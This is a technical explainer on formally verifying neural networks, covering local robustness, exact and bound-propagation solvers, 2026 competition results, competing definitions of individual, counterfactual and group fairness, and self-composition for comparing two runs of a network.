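# Fairness, absence of backdoors and robustness as verifiable properties of neural networks

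## What it means to verify a neural network, starting from local robustness

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. Its methods come from software verification, where engineers use automatic provers to show that a program cannot overflow or crash. Neural networks need something similar because even one that classifies photographs very accurately may change its answer when somebody alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Most verification work so far has tried to prove that none exist close to a particular input, a property known as local robustness.

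Fairness and the absence of backdoors can take much the same mathematical form as local robustness. Fairness here has the narrow sense that a protected feature, such as sex or race, must not affect the classification. A backdoor is a fixed pattern, such as a few bright pixels in a corner, that pushes inputs in general into a class chosen by an attacker. Work on both properties relies heavily on methods that researchers first built for local robustness.

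### Networks, classifiers and specifications

A ReLU network turns a list of n numbers, the input x, into m output numbers by alternating two operations. An affine map multiplies the current list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative entry with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Starting from y⁽⁰⁾ = x, layer i computes

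z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  y⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾),

and the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Each entry of y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of one neuron. Training chooses the weights and constants. Verification starts afterwards, when they no longer change.

The network computes one score per class, s₁(x) to sₘ(x), and the classifier f assigns x the class with the highest score. A specification is a precise statement of what f must do. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, which in words is "for all x in D, f(x) lies in S". For example, D might contain every slightly altered version of one photograph, and S might contain only the class "stop sign". For networks that output numbers rather than classes, S is a range of acceptable values.

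A verifier is a program that takes the network and the specification and tries to determine whether the network meets the specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier as searching for a counterexample, an x in D whose output falls outside S, and either finding one or concluding that none exists. Many verifiers can also return "unknown".

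Testing cannot reach the same conclusion, because it runs the network on a finite list of inputs and D usually contains infinitely many. Even if each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can move up or down by only a tiny amount, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, extreme cases alone, in which every pixel is at one end of its range. A clever search for failures works better than random sampling, but finding none still proves little. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes several defences against adversarial examples that looked successful when published but then failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

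*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines the two most important standards for a verifier, soundness and completeness. A sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete one settles every case in finite time. That time may be years, however, and Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete verifier resolves only a fraction of its queries, just as an incomplete one does.

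### Local robustness

Fix a reference input x₀, for instance one image from a test set, and a radius ε > 0. The classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x₀).

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition allows every pixel to change by up to ε at the same time. Other measures of distance also work, but this one is the most common. If c is the class of x₀, a proof must show that the score difference s_c(x) − s_j(x) is positive for every other class j and every x within the radius. The smallest value of that difference is the margin.

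The reference input x₀ is fixed and only x ranges over a set, so a counterexample is a single input. Anyone can check it by running the network and seeing that the class differs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, contrast this with global robustness, where both inputs vary and a counterexample is a pair. A counterexample to fairness is also a pair, as Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) formulate the property in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

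Each proof covers only the neighbourhood around one input, so researchers repeat the check for many test inputs and report the share for which the network gives the correct class throughout the neighbourhood.

### Exact solving: each ReLU as two cases

The ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts of a ReLU network, and each one is linear on either side of zero. A ReLU outputs its input z unchanged when z is positive (the active case) and outputs 0 when z is negative (the inactive case). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single affine map, and a standard linear programming solver can determine whether any input compatible with those states violates the specification. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which can be too many to check one by one.

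Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, a family of methods for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs these violations step by step and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, so many ReLUs are never split.

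Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Among other properties, they proved that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

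Mixed-integer programming does the same job with different machinery. It solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here those variables record the state of each ReLU. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU certainly lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. Neither case needs a choice. Only when the range straddles zero is the neuron unstable, and then Tjeng and colleagues describe its output y with a binary variable a:

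y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a,  a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. *SART* (2026), which aims to reduce the number of binary variables, still starts by sorting neurons into the same three states.

Solving time depends mostly on how many neurons are unstable, and so on how tight the bounds l and u are. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. Their full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. When they computed l and u for the whole input space instead of the small region around each image, the average rose to 57.96 seconds. Inside a small region, a large share of the ReLUs never change state, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states for them. Properties over the whole input space don't get this speedup.

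With it, the method handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, which was large for the time. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, it found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the rest.

### Bound propagation, and how it raises a false alarm

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the neurons can take, rather than the exact set of outputs the network can produce. If even the worst value in the final range satisfies the specification, the property holds. Otherwise, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

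The simplest version is interval arithmetic, and a network with one input and two hidden neurons, much like the running example of Katz and colleagues, is enough to see it succeed and fail. Let the hidden neurons be

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),

and let there be two classes, A with the constant score 1.5 and B with the score h₁ + h₂. At the reference input x₀ = 0 the scores are 1.5 and 0, so the class is A. Is the classifier robust there for ε = 1? It is. One of the two neurons is always zero and the other equals the size of x, so B's score is |x|, which never exceeds 1. The margin is at least 0.5.

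Interval arithmetic proceeds as follows.

1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and therefore −x lies in [−1, 1] too.
2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ lies in [0, 1].
3. Their sum, the score of B, lies in [0, 2].
4. The score of A minus the score of B lies in [1.5 − 2, 1.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 1.5].

The lower end is negative, so the calculation cannot rule out that B wins. But the value −0.5 requires both h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which would take x = 1 and x = −1 at once. The over-approximation treats the two neurons as independent, so it includes outputs that no input produces. Fukuda and colleagues call such a reported violation a false alarm. Running the network on the suspected inputs exposes it, because the margin is 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = −1. This does not prove robustness, since some other x might still fail.

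Branch and bound solves this by splitting the input range in half. On [0, 1] the value −x is never positive, so h₂ is exactly 0, h₁ lies in [0, 1], and the difference in scores lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The half [−1, 0] gives the same range with the neurons swapped. Both lower bounds are positive, which proves robustness over the whole range. With ε = 2 the same procedure could not prove robustness, because x = 2, where the score of B is 2, is a real counterexample.

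The algorithm keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It picks one and bounds the margin on it. If the lower bound is positive, the algorithm removes the piece. If the upper bound is negative, every point in the piece is a counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the piece again. When the list is empty, the property holds. Boetius and colleagues point out that even crude interval arithmetic is a complete method when combined with repeated bisection of the input region.

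Halving one pixel's range at a time is slow on an image with thousands of pixels, so tools for larger networks often split on a hidden neuron instead. They treat the neuron's active and inactive cases separately, so its ReLU is linear in each case and needs no approximation. Exact methods use the same case distinctions, but approximate methods add them only where the bounds are too loose. The choice of neuron greatly affects speed, and much of the research goes into estimating which split will tighten the final bounds the most.

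Better bounds also mean fewer splits. Allowing the variable a in the mixed-integer constraints to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a sloping upper bound on each ReLU, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. This completes the proof without any split, because the bounds are functions of x and so preserve the link between h₁ and h₂ that plain intervals lose. Most of the leading verifiers propagate linear bounds of roughly this kind.

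### How large a network current tools can handle

The best evidence comes from an annual competition whose organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

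That total makes the field look slightly better than it is. Nearly a third of the problems, 1,080, come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Their input is a language model's numerical summary of a sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model itself. Without this benchmark, the winner's share falls from 94% to 91%, and that share varies widely between benchmarks.

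| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
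| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

In 2017, some checks on the aircraft networks ran for days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the table, and the winner proved every property about it. But some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes per problem. The vision transformers are some two thousand times smaller, yet the winner could not settle 77 of 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each, even at a radius of 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Attention layers contain products and exponentials that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also returned ten incorrect results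 on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark leaves out nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose a tool that reports false proofs.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At ε = 2/255, one of them has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%, and α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness for 66.04% of the test images. At ε = 8/255, a network of the same design has an accuracy of only 57.19%, and the proven share falls to 35.49%. For a wider version at the smaller radius, 14.33% of the images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. No network in the competition is close to the size of a large language model. Manino and colleagues put the limit in 2025 at somewhat over a million neurons, with anything past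 a few million still a challenge.

### What a local proof leaves open

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of x₀, and even proofs for many neighbourhoods may not cover the inputs that matter. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that on MNIST, proofs around the training images covered 0% of the test images. A new handwritten digit typically lies further from its nearest training image than that image's closest adversarial example does, so a region small enough to be provable is usually too small to contain the new digit. Geng and colleagues raised coverage to as much as 84% by defining regions by patterns of active and inactive neurons instead of distances, but this makes the specification depend on the network under test.

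Protected features raise a different difficulty because they change in large steps. Suppose a credit model scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and codes sex as 0 or 1. Switching the code changes that feature by 1, so a proof at ε = 0.1 does not show that a man and an otherwise identical woman get the same answer. Raising ε to 1 would let every other feature take any value as well, and only a classifier that gives everybody the same answer would pass. Setting a separate radius for each feature (1 for sex, 0 for the rest) works for one chosen applicant, but the proof does not cover people outside the sample. Covering them requires letting both inputs vary and running the network twice, which the competition's specification language could not express directly until its 2026 version.

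Testing local robustness does not show whether a classifier has a backdoor, for two reasons. First, the trigger completely overwrites a patch of pixels, so the altered image lies far outside any small radius around the original. A classifier can pass the test on a thousand images at ε = 0.1 and still put all of them into the same class when a white square appears in the corner. Second, a backdoor uses one pattern that works on many images, whereas local robustness considers each image separately and allows each its own perturbation. A classifier can therefore fail the test on a thousand images through unrelated perturbations, none of which works on a second image, and have no backdoor.

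## Fairness as insensitivity to a protected feature: the definitions and their limits

Most verifiers use a definition of fairness that requires the predicted class to stay the same when only the protected feature changes. A verifier can check this from the network alone, without any data about real people. Machine learning research has produced several other definitions of fairness, some of which conflict with this one.

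### Individual fairness at one input and over a whole domain

Write an input as (x, a), where a is the protected feature and x is the list of all the others. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give a definition for a single input and another for a whole domain. A classifier f is individually fair at the input (x, a) if

f(x, a′) = f(x, a) for every value a′ that the protected feature can take.

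It is individually fair over a domain if this holds at every input in the domain:

for all x, a, a′: f(x, a) = f(x, a′).

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender (0 or 1) and years of experience from 0 to 5, which makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. With five years of experience, the woman and the man both get a positive answer if they score 5 and a negative one if they score 1. The network is fair at these four inputs, because fairness requires only that the two answers match, even if they are bad ones. But with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the woman gets a positive answer and the man a negative one. This pair is a counterexample, so the network is not fair over the whole domain.

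If the protected feature has only a few values, checking fairness at one input requires no verifier, only running the network once for each value and comparing the outputs. Fairness over a domain is much harder to establish because there are usually far too many pairs of inputs to list. "Individual fairness" alone usually means fairness over the whole domain, as it does in Zhang and Sun (2025), *Correct-By-Construction*.

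In software research, a 2-safety property is a requirement whose violation takes two runs to show. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) classifies both fairness and global robustness as 2-safety properties.

If f(x, a) is the same for every a, then there is a function g with f(x, a) = g(x). A proof of individual fairness therefore shows that the network, although it receives the protected feature, makes the same decisions as a function that does not. Most of the definition's strengths and weaknesses follow from this.

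### A credit example

Suppose that a bank decides on loans with a network that has a single hidden neuron. The input x is the applicant's credit record on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is a protected feature with the values 0 and 1. The network computes

s = ReLU(2x + 0.2a) − 1

and accepts the applicant if s ≥ 0. The sum inside the ReLU is never negative, so the condition for acceptance is simply 2x + 0.2a ≥ 1. An applicant with a = 0 needs x ≥ 0.5, while an applicant with a = 1 needs only x ≥ 0.4. Below 0.4 the network rejects both, and from 0.5 upwards it accepts both. It is unfair exactly for x in [0.4, 0.5).

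Local robustness and fairness can differ at the same input of this network. The network rejects the applicant with x = 0.45 and a = 0. Changing x by up to 0.04 gives at most 0.49, which is still rejected, so the network is robust at this input for that radius. But it is unfair there, because it accepts the applicant with x = 0.45 and a = 1. At x = 0.55 and a = 0, the network is fair, because it accepts the applicant for either value of a. But it is not robust to changes of 0.1, because it rejects the applicant when x falls to 0.45. Switching a from 0 to 1 has the same effect on the score as raising x by 0.1. The results of both checks depend on how far x is from the boundary, but the fairness check changes a, while the robustness check changes x.

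In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) measure how far a program is from this kind of fairness. Their causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the protected features can change the output. The score is zero for a fair program, and 10% for the credit network if every x in [0, 1] counts equally. They define it for features with finitely many values, so a continuous feature such as income has to be divided into bins first.

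They also prove that adding a protected feature to the list never lowers the score. A program might change its answer for 5% of inputs when only sex changes, and for 12% when sex and race may both change. However, separate checks are enough to establish a score of zero if the domain contains every combination of values. A classifier that is fair with respect to sex and race separately is then fair with respect to both together, because changing one feature and then the other leaves the answer the same at each step.

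### Tolerances, and similar treatment for similar people

The basic definition compares only exact matches. If a bank accepts a man of 40 and rejects a woman of 41 with an otherwise identical record, the pair is not a counterexample, because their ages differ. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, therefore define a relaxed version, ε-fairness, in which each unprotected feature i may differ by up to a tolerance εᵢ, for instance five years for age:

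for all x, x′ and all a ≠ a′: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, then f(x, a) = f(x′, a′).

"Relaxed" refers to the condition for comparing two people. Relaxing it makes the requirement on the classifier stricter, because more pairs have to get matching answers. Every ε-fair classifier is also fair in the basic sense, but not the other way round. Setting all tolerances to zero gives back the basic definition. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses tolerances in almost the same way, but also compares people who have the same protected value.

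Biswas and Rajan also let the user restrict the domain. A developer might check fairness only for applicants who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales. This narrower property is easier to prove, but the proof doesn't cover anyone else.

The broader principle that similar people should get similar treatment comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier is randomised: it assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A metric d(x, y) between 0 and 1 states how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for all pairs of people,

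D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between two distributions. Mathematicians call a bound of this form a Lipschitz condition. If there are only two outcomes, and D is the usual total variation distance, the left-hand side is just the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. Suppose one applicant has a 70% chance and another is at distance 0.1. The second applicant's chance must then lie between 60% and 80%.

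The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes this condition as a generalisation of causal discrimination. If d = 0 for any two people who differ only in the protected feature, they must have identical chances, which means identical answers when the classifier is deterministic. The condition is strict for a deterministic classifier because everybody's chance is either 0 or 1, so any two people at a distance below 1 must get the same answer.

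The difficulty is choosing the metric d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They also call its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. The tolerances in ε-fairness are a crude metric because they class two people as either similar or not. Setting the tolerance for age at five years, for example, is a judgement about lending that a verifier cannot check.

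### Why flipping one coordinate is not a counterfactual

Changing a while keeping x fixed generally doesn't answer the question "would this woman have got the loan if she had been a man?" If she had been a man, her salary, occupation and credit history might have been different too, and the test holds all of these constant.

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues address the question with a causal model. The model contains the observed features, unobserved background factors U, and an equation for each observed feature that gives its value in terms of its causes. They compute a counterfactual in three steps, which they adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

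1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what is known about the person.
2. Action: set the protected feature to its other value.
3. Prediction: keep the background factors, recalculate everything that depends on the protected feature, and run the predictor on the result.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if this leaves the distribution of its output unchanged for every person:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

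The subscript A←a′ means that the action step has set the protected feature to a′.

The network in the credit example is individually unfair for x in [0.4, 0.5), but it can still be counterfactually fair. Suppose that past discrimination has lowered the credit records of everyone with a = 1, so that x = u − 0.1a, where u is the applicant's actual reliability and lies between 0.1 and 1. For an applicant with x = 0.45 and a = 1, abduction gives u = 0.55. Setting a to 0 and recalculating gives x = 0.55. The actual score is 2 × 0.45 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, and the counterfactual score is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. The two scores agree for every applicant because 2x + 0.2a = 2u, so the score depends only on u.

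Without the term 0.2a, the network accepts everyone with x ≥ 0.5 and ignores a, so it is individually fair. But it rejects the applicant with x = 0.45 and a = 1, who would have had a record of 0.55 and received a loan if a had been 0. The same happens to everyone with a = 1 and a reliability in [0.5, 0.6).

Kusner and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anybody else. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. Adding race, the protected feature, to a linear regression on colour makes the prediction counterfactually fair, because the regression can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

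Kim and colleagues describe their notion, in which only the protected feature changes, as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. This is accurate only if no other input depends on the protected feature. Otherwise, two inputs with the same x but different values of a describe different people rather than the same person in two worlds. In the credit example, a record of 0.45 belongs to somebody with a reliability of 0.45 if a = 0, and to somebody with a reliability of 0.55 if a = 1. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* makes the same point with the equation X = A + U.

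Counterfactual fairness also has a serious weakness, because nobody can fully test the causal model it relies on. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally identify the right set. In the credit example, the verdicts on the two networks depend on the number 0.1, and they would swap if a had no effect on x. A verifier could in principle check a network together with a deterministic causal model, but the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

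Their main experiment used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. They assumed a causal model in which race and sex affect both test scores and grades, and changed each student's race within the model. Predictions shifted even when the predictor did not receive race or sex, though less than when it did. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a very weak link to test scores in the fitted model. The counterfactually fair predictors were somewhat less accurate, with root-mean-square errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the predictor without race and sex and 0.873 for the one with all features.

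### Demographic parity, which needs a population

Demographic parity compares groups instead of individuals. A classifier satisfies it if the probability of acceptance is the same in both groups:

P(f = accept | a = 0) = P(f = accept | a = 1).

These are probabilities over a population, and a network's weights contain no information about who will apply, so the same network can satisfy parity in one town and violate it in another. The table shows this for the two credit networks, with and without past discrimination that lowered the records of group a = 1. Reliability u is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 in both groups.

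| Criterion | Network that uses a | Network that ignores a |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | fails for x in [0.4, 0.5) | holds |
| Counterfactual fairness if x = u − 0.1a | holds | fails for u in [0.5, 0.6) |
| Counterfactual fairness if x = u | fails for x in [0.4, 0.5) | holds |
| Acceptance rates (a = 0, a = 1) if x = u − 0.1a | 56%, 56% | 56%, 44% |
| Acceptance rates (a = 0, a = 1) if x = u | 56%, 67% | 56%, 56% |

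Only the verdict on individual fairness is the same in both cases, so a verifier can check this property before anyone knows who the applicants will be.

Demographic parity also cannot be refuted by a single counterexample. If a man gets a loan and an otherwise identical woman does not, that pair refutes individual fairness, but parity may still hold because other decisions may balance it out. Even a thousand such pairs do not establish the overall rates, so refuting parity requires calculating or estimating the approval rates for men and women in a stated population. Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one, and note that earlier verifiers of group fairness used probabilistic techniques.

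Parity compares only the groups' average rates, so it can hide obvious discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that gives loans to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups receive loans at the same rate, but only green applicants are judged on their savings. Parity can also hold when a program favours one group in some cases and the other group in equally many others. Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a sufficient definition of fairness for similar reasons.

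The two kinds of fairness are mathematically linked, but the link rests on a strong assumption. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if every combination of feature values counts equally, the gap between group acceptance rates never exceeds the causal discrimination score, so an individually fair program has no gap. But counting this way gives both groups the same distribution of income, savings and every other feature, which is rarely true of real applicants. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version. Their Lipschitz condition guarantees parity if and only if the two groups are close in earthmover distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it look like the other.

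Some group measures also require data on true outcomes. Equality of opportunity, for instance, requires equal acceptance rates among people who deserve a positive answer, such as applicants who would repay the loan. The outcome data may be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records from a city where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The records show only who was caught, so a classifier can satisfy the criterion on these data and still reproduce the effects of unequal policing.

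### Proxies and constant classifiers

Deleting the protected column before training makes a classifier individually fair, and the proof is trivial because the network cannot depend on the feature directly. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as too permissive, because features such as postcodes can correlate strongly with ethnicity. The network can use the postcode as a proxy and discriminate almost as effectively as before.

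Galhotra and colleagues describe how Amazon used software in 2016 to choose the parts of the United States where it would offer free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, so it would have passed a check of individual fairness with respect to race. But it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service. After public criticism, Amazon changed course within days.

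A constant classifier also counts as fair. Zhang and Sun prove that fair networks exist by setting every weight to zero and every bias to a fixed number, so that all inputs produce the same output. Such a classifier is also locally robust. It is a smaller problem than proxies because an ordinary accuracy test exposes it immediately, whereas using a proxy such as the postcode may well make the predictions more accurate, so the test does not expose it.

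Defenders of individual fairness usually argue that it at least rules out direct use of the protected feature. It does so for every possible applicant, including those with rare combinations of features that no test set contains. If the property fails, the counterexample is a specific pair of people, which is more persuasive than a statistic. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who wanted a tool that could produce a hundred examples of a problem, because colleagues would then be much more likely to accept that it needed solving.

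Deleting the column achieves the same thing, but a proof can still be useful for two reasons. First, an auditor may have to assess a finished network that already takes the feature as an input, and the owner may not want to retrain it. Second, datasets do not always store protected features separately. Zhang and Sun point out that one widely used credit dataset combines sex and marital status in a single column, with values such as "male, single". Deleting that column to remove sex also removes marital status. Both uses are narrower than the word "fairness" suggests.

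Tolerances help to some extent with proxies. If the tolerance for postcode covers all postcodes, postcode in effect becomes a second protected feature, and the classifier must give the same answer wherever the applicant lives. But someone must first identify the proxy, and the classifier loses any legitimate information the postcode contained. Features that look harmless individually may also reveal race in combination. Dwork and colleagues' metric is more flexible because it can define similarity by creditworthiness instead of by individual features. Redlining, the practice of refusing service to whole neighbourhoods, then violates the condition if equally creditworthy people live elsewhere.

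Causal models and group measures address proxies more directly because they take account of how the protected feature relates to the others. Both require information from outside the network, and much of what causal models require cannot be tested. A proof of individual fairness shows that the protected feature has no direct influence, but it does not show that the system does not discriminate, because the network may still use proxies. Whether removing the direct influence is desirable depends on the case. In the credit example, if past discrimination has distorted the records, a network that ignores the protected feature preserves the distortion.

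### Why tolerances rule out every useful classifier

If the definition of fairness allows a tolerance in x, a network can violate it even while ignoring the protected feature a. The credit network that ignores a accepts everyone with x ≥ 0.5. With a tolerance of ε = 0.02, an applicant with x = 0.49 and a = 0 counts as similar to one with x = 0.51 and a = 1. The network rejects the first and accepts the second, so the pair is a counterexample to ε-fairness. A smaller tolerance does not help, because for any ε > 0 there are two applicants on opposite sides of 0.5 who are close enough to count as similar.

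The same problem affects global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued features can satisfy this for some ε > 0 only if it gives all inputs the same class. On the straight line between two inputs with different classes, the class must change somewhere, and there are points of both classes arbitrarily close to that place. In the paper's example, a linear classifier classifies all five of its training points correctly and has its boundary at about 0.6946. The training point at 0.7 is robust only for ε below 0.0054, and a point exactly on the boundary is not robust for any ε.

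Izza and Marques-Silva then argue that published proofs of local robustness must also be wrong. This does not follow, because the neighbourhood of one chosen input need not contain any part of the decision boundary.

ε-fairness might seem to escape the problem, because it only compares people with different protected values. It does not, as a short argument shows. Let x and x′ be within the tolerances of each other, and let a and a′ be two different protected values.

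1. The inputs (x, a) and (x, a′) differ only in the protected feature, so ε-fairness gives them the same class.
2. The inputs (x, a′) and (x′, a) have different protected values and are within the tolerances, so they have the same class too.
3. Therefore (x, a) and (x′, a) have the same class, although they share the same protected value.

An ε-fair classifier is therefore globally robust with respect to the unprotected features. It makes little difference whether the definition includes pairs with the same protected value, as Khedr and Shoukry's does. If ε = 0.05, one can go from x = 0 to x = 1 in twenty steps, and the class must stay the same at every step. A classifier is not ε-fair if a single step within the tolerances can cross its decision boundary.

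There are exceptions, but they do not help much. If age is a whole number of years, a tolerance of half a year leaves the basic property unchanged, but with a tolerance of five years the problem returns. Categorical features usually have a tolerance of zero, so two people with different occupations never count as similar, and the classifier may treat them differently. Athavale and colleagues criticise the earlier work of Khedr and Shoukry and of Biswas and Rajan on these grounds. If occupation must match exactly and income may differ slightly, a classifier that satisfies the property can give each occupation its own fixed answer but cannot take income into account. The domain could also exclude all inputs near the boundary, but a bank will still have applicants with average records.

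Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem through randomisation. Suppose d is five times the difference in x, up to a maximum of 1. A bank could then raise the chance of acceptance steadily from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.6, and similar applicants would always have similar chances. The drawback is that the outcome is random for everyone in between, so two applicants with x = 0.5 and identical records may get different answers.

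A classifier without randomness needs some other exemption for inputs near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class for inputs where the network cannot certify its answer. Two inputs within ε of each other must not have different ordinary classes, but either may have the extra class, so the extra class forms a buffer along the boundary. Athavale and colleagues instead compare two inputs only if the network is sufficiently confident about at least one of them. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adopts this condition, with slight changes, for networks with binary inputs.

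## How a verifier compares two runs of the same network

A counterexample to fairness is a pair of people, but most verifiers search for a single input. The usual solution is to combine two copies of the network into a larger one and verify an ordinary property of that. This is easy to set up, but a verifier is unlikely to find a proof unless it uses the fact that the two copies do almost the same thing.

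### Hyperproperties and 2-safety

In software verification, a trace is the record of one run of a program. For a neural network, it lists the values of all neurons for one input. An ordinary property is a condition that each trace must meet on its own, for instance that the highest class probability is at least 0.6. In 2008 the computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for conditions that relate several traces. Formally, a property is a set of permitted traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends on all its runs together. A 2-safety property is a hyperproperty for which two runs are always enough to show a violation.

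The standard example of a property that compares two runs comes from computer security. A program does not leak a secret if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret is in each run. Individual fairness has the same form, with the protected feature as the secret and the class as the public output. Global robustness also compares two runs, but on inputs that are close to each other.

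### Reducing two runs to one

The reduction to an ordinary specification has four steps.

1. Duplicate the network. The second copy has the same weights and constants, but its own input (x′, a′) and its own variable for each neuron.
2. Tie the unprotected features by requiring x = x′, and let x range over the whole domain.
3. Let the protected features a and a′ take any two different values.
4. Ask whether the two copies can give different classes. If the verifier proves that they cannot, the network is individually fair over the domain.

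For global robustness, the two inputs must instead differ by at most ε in each feature. Researchers call this construction self-composition and the resulting network a product network.

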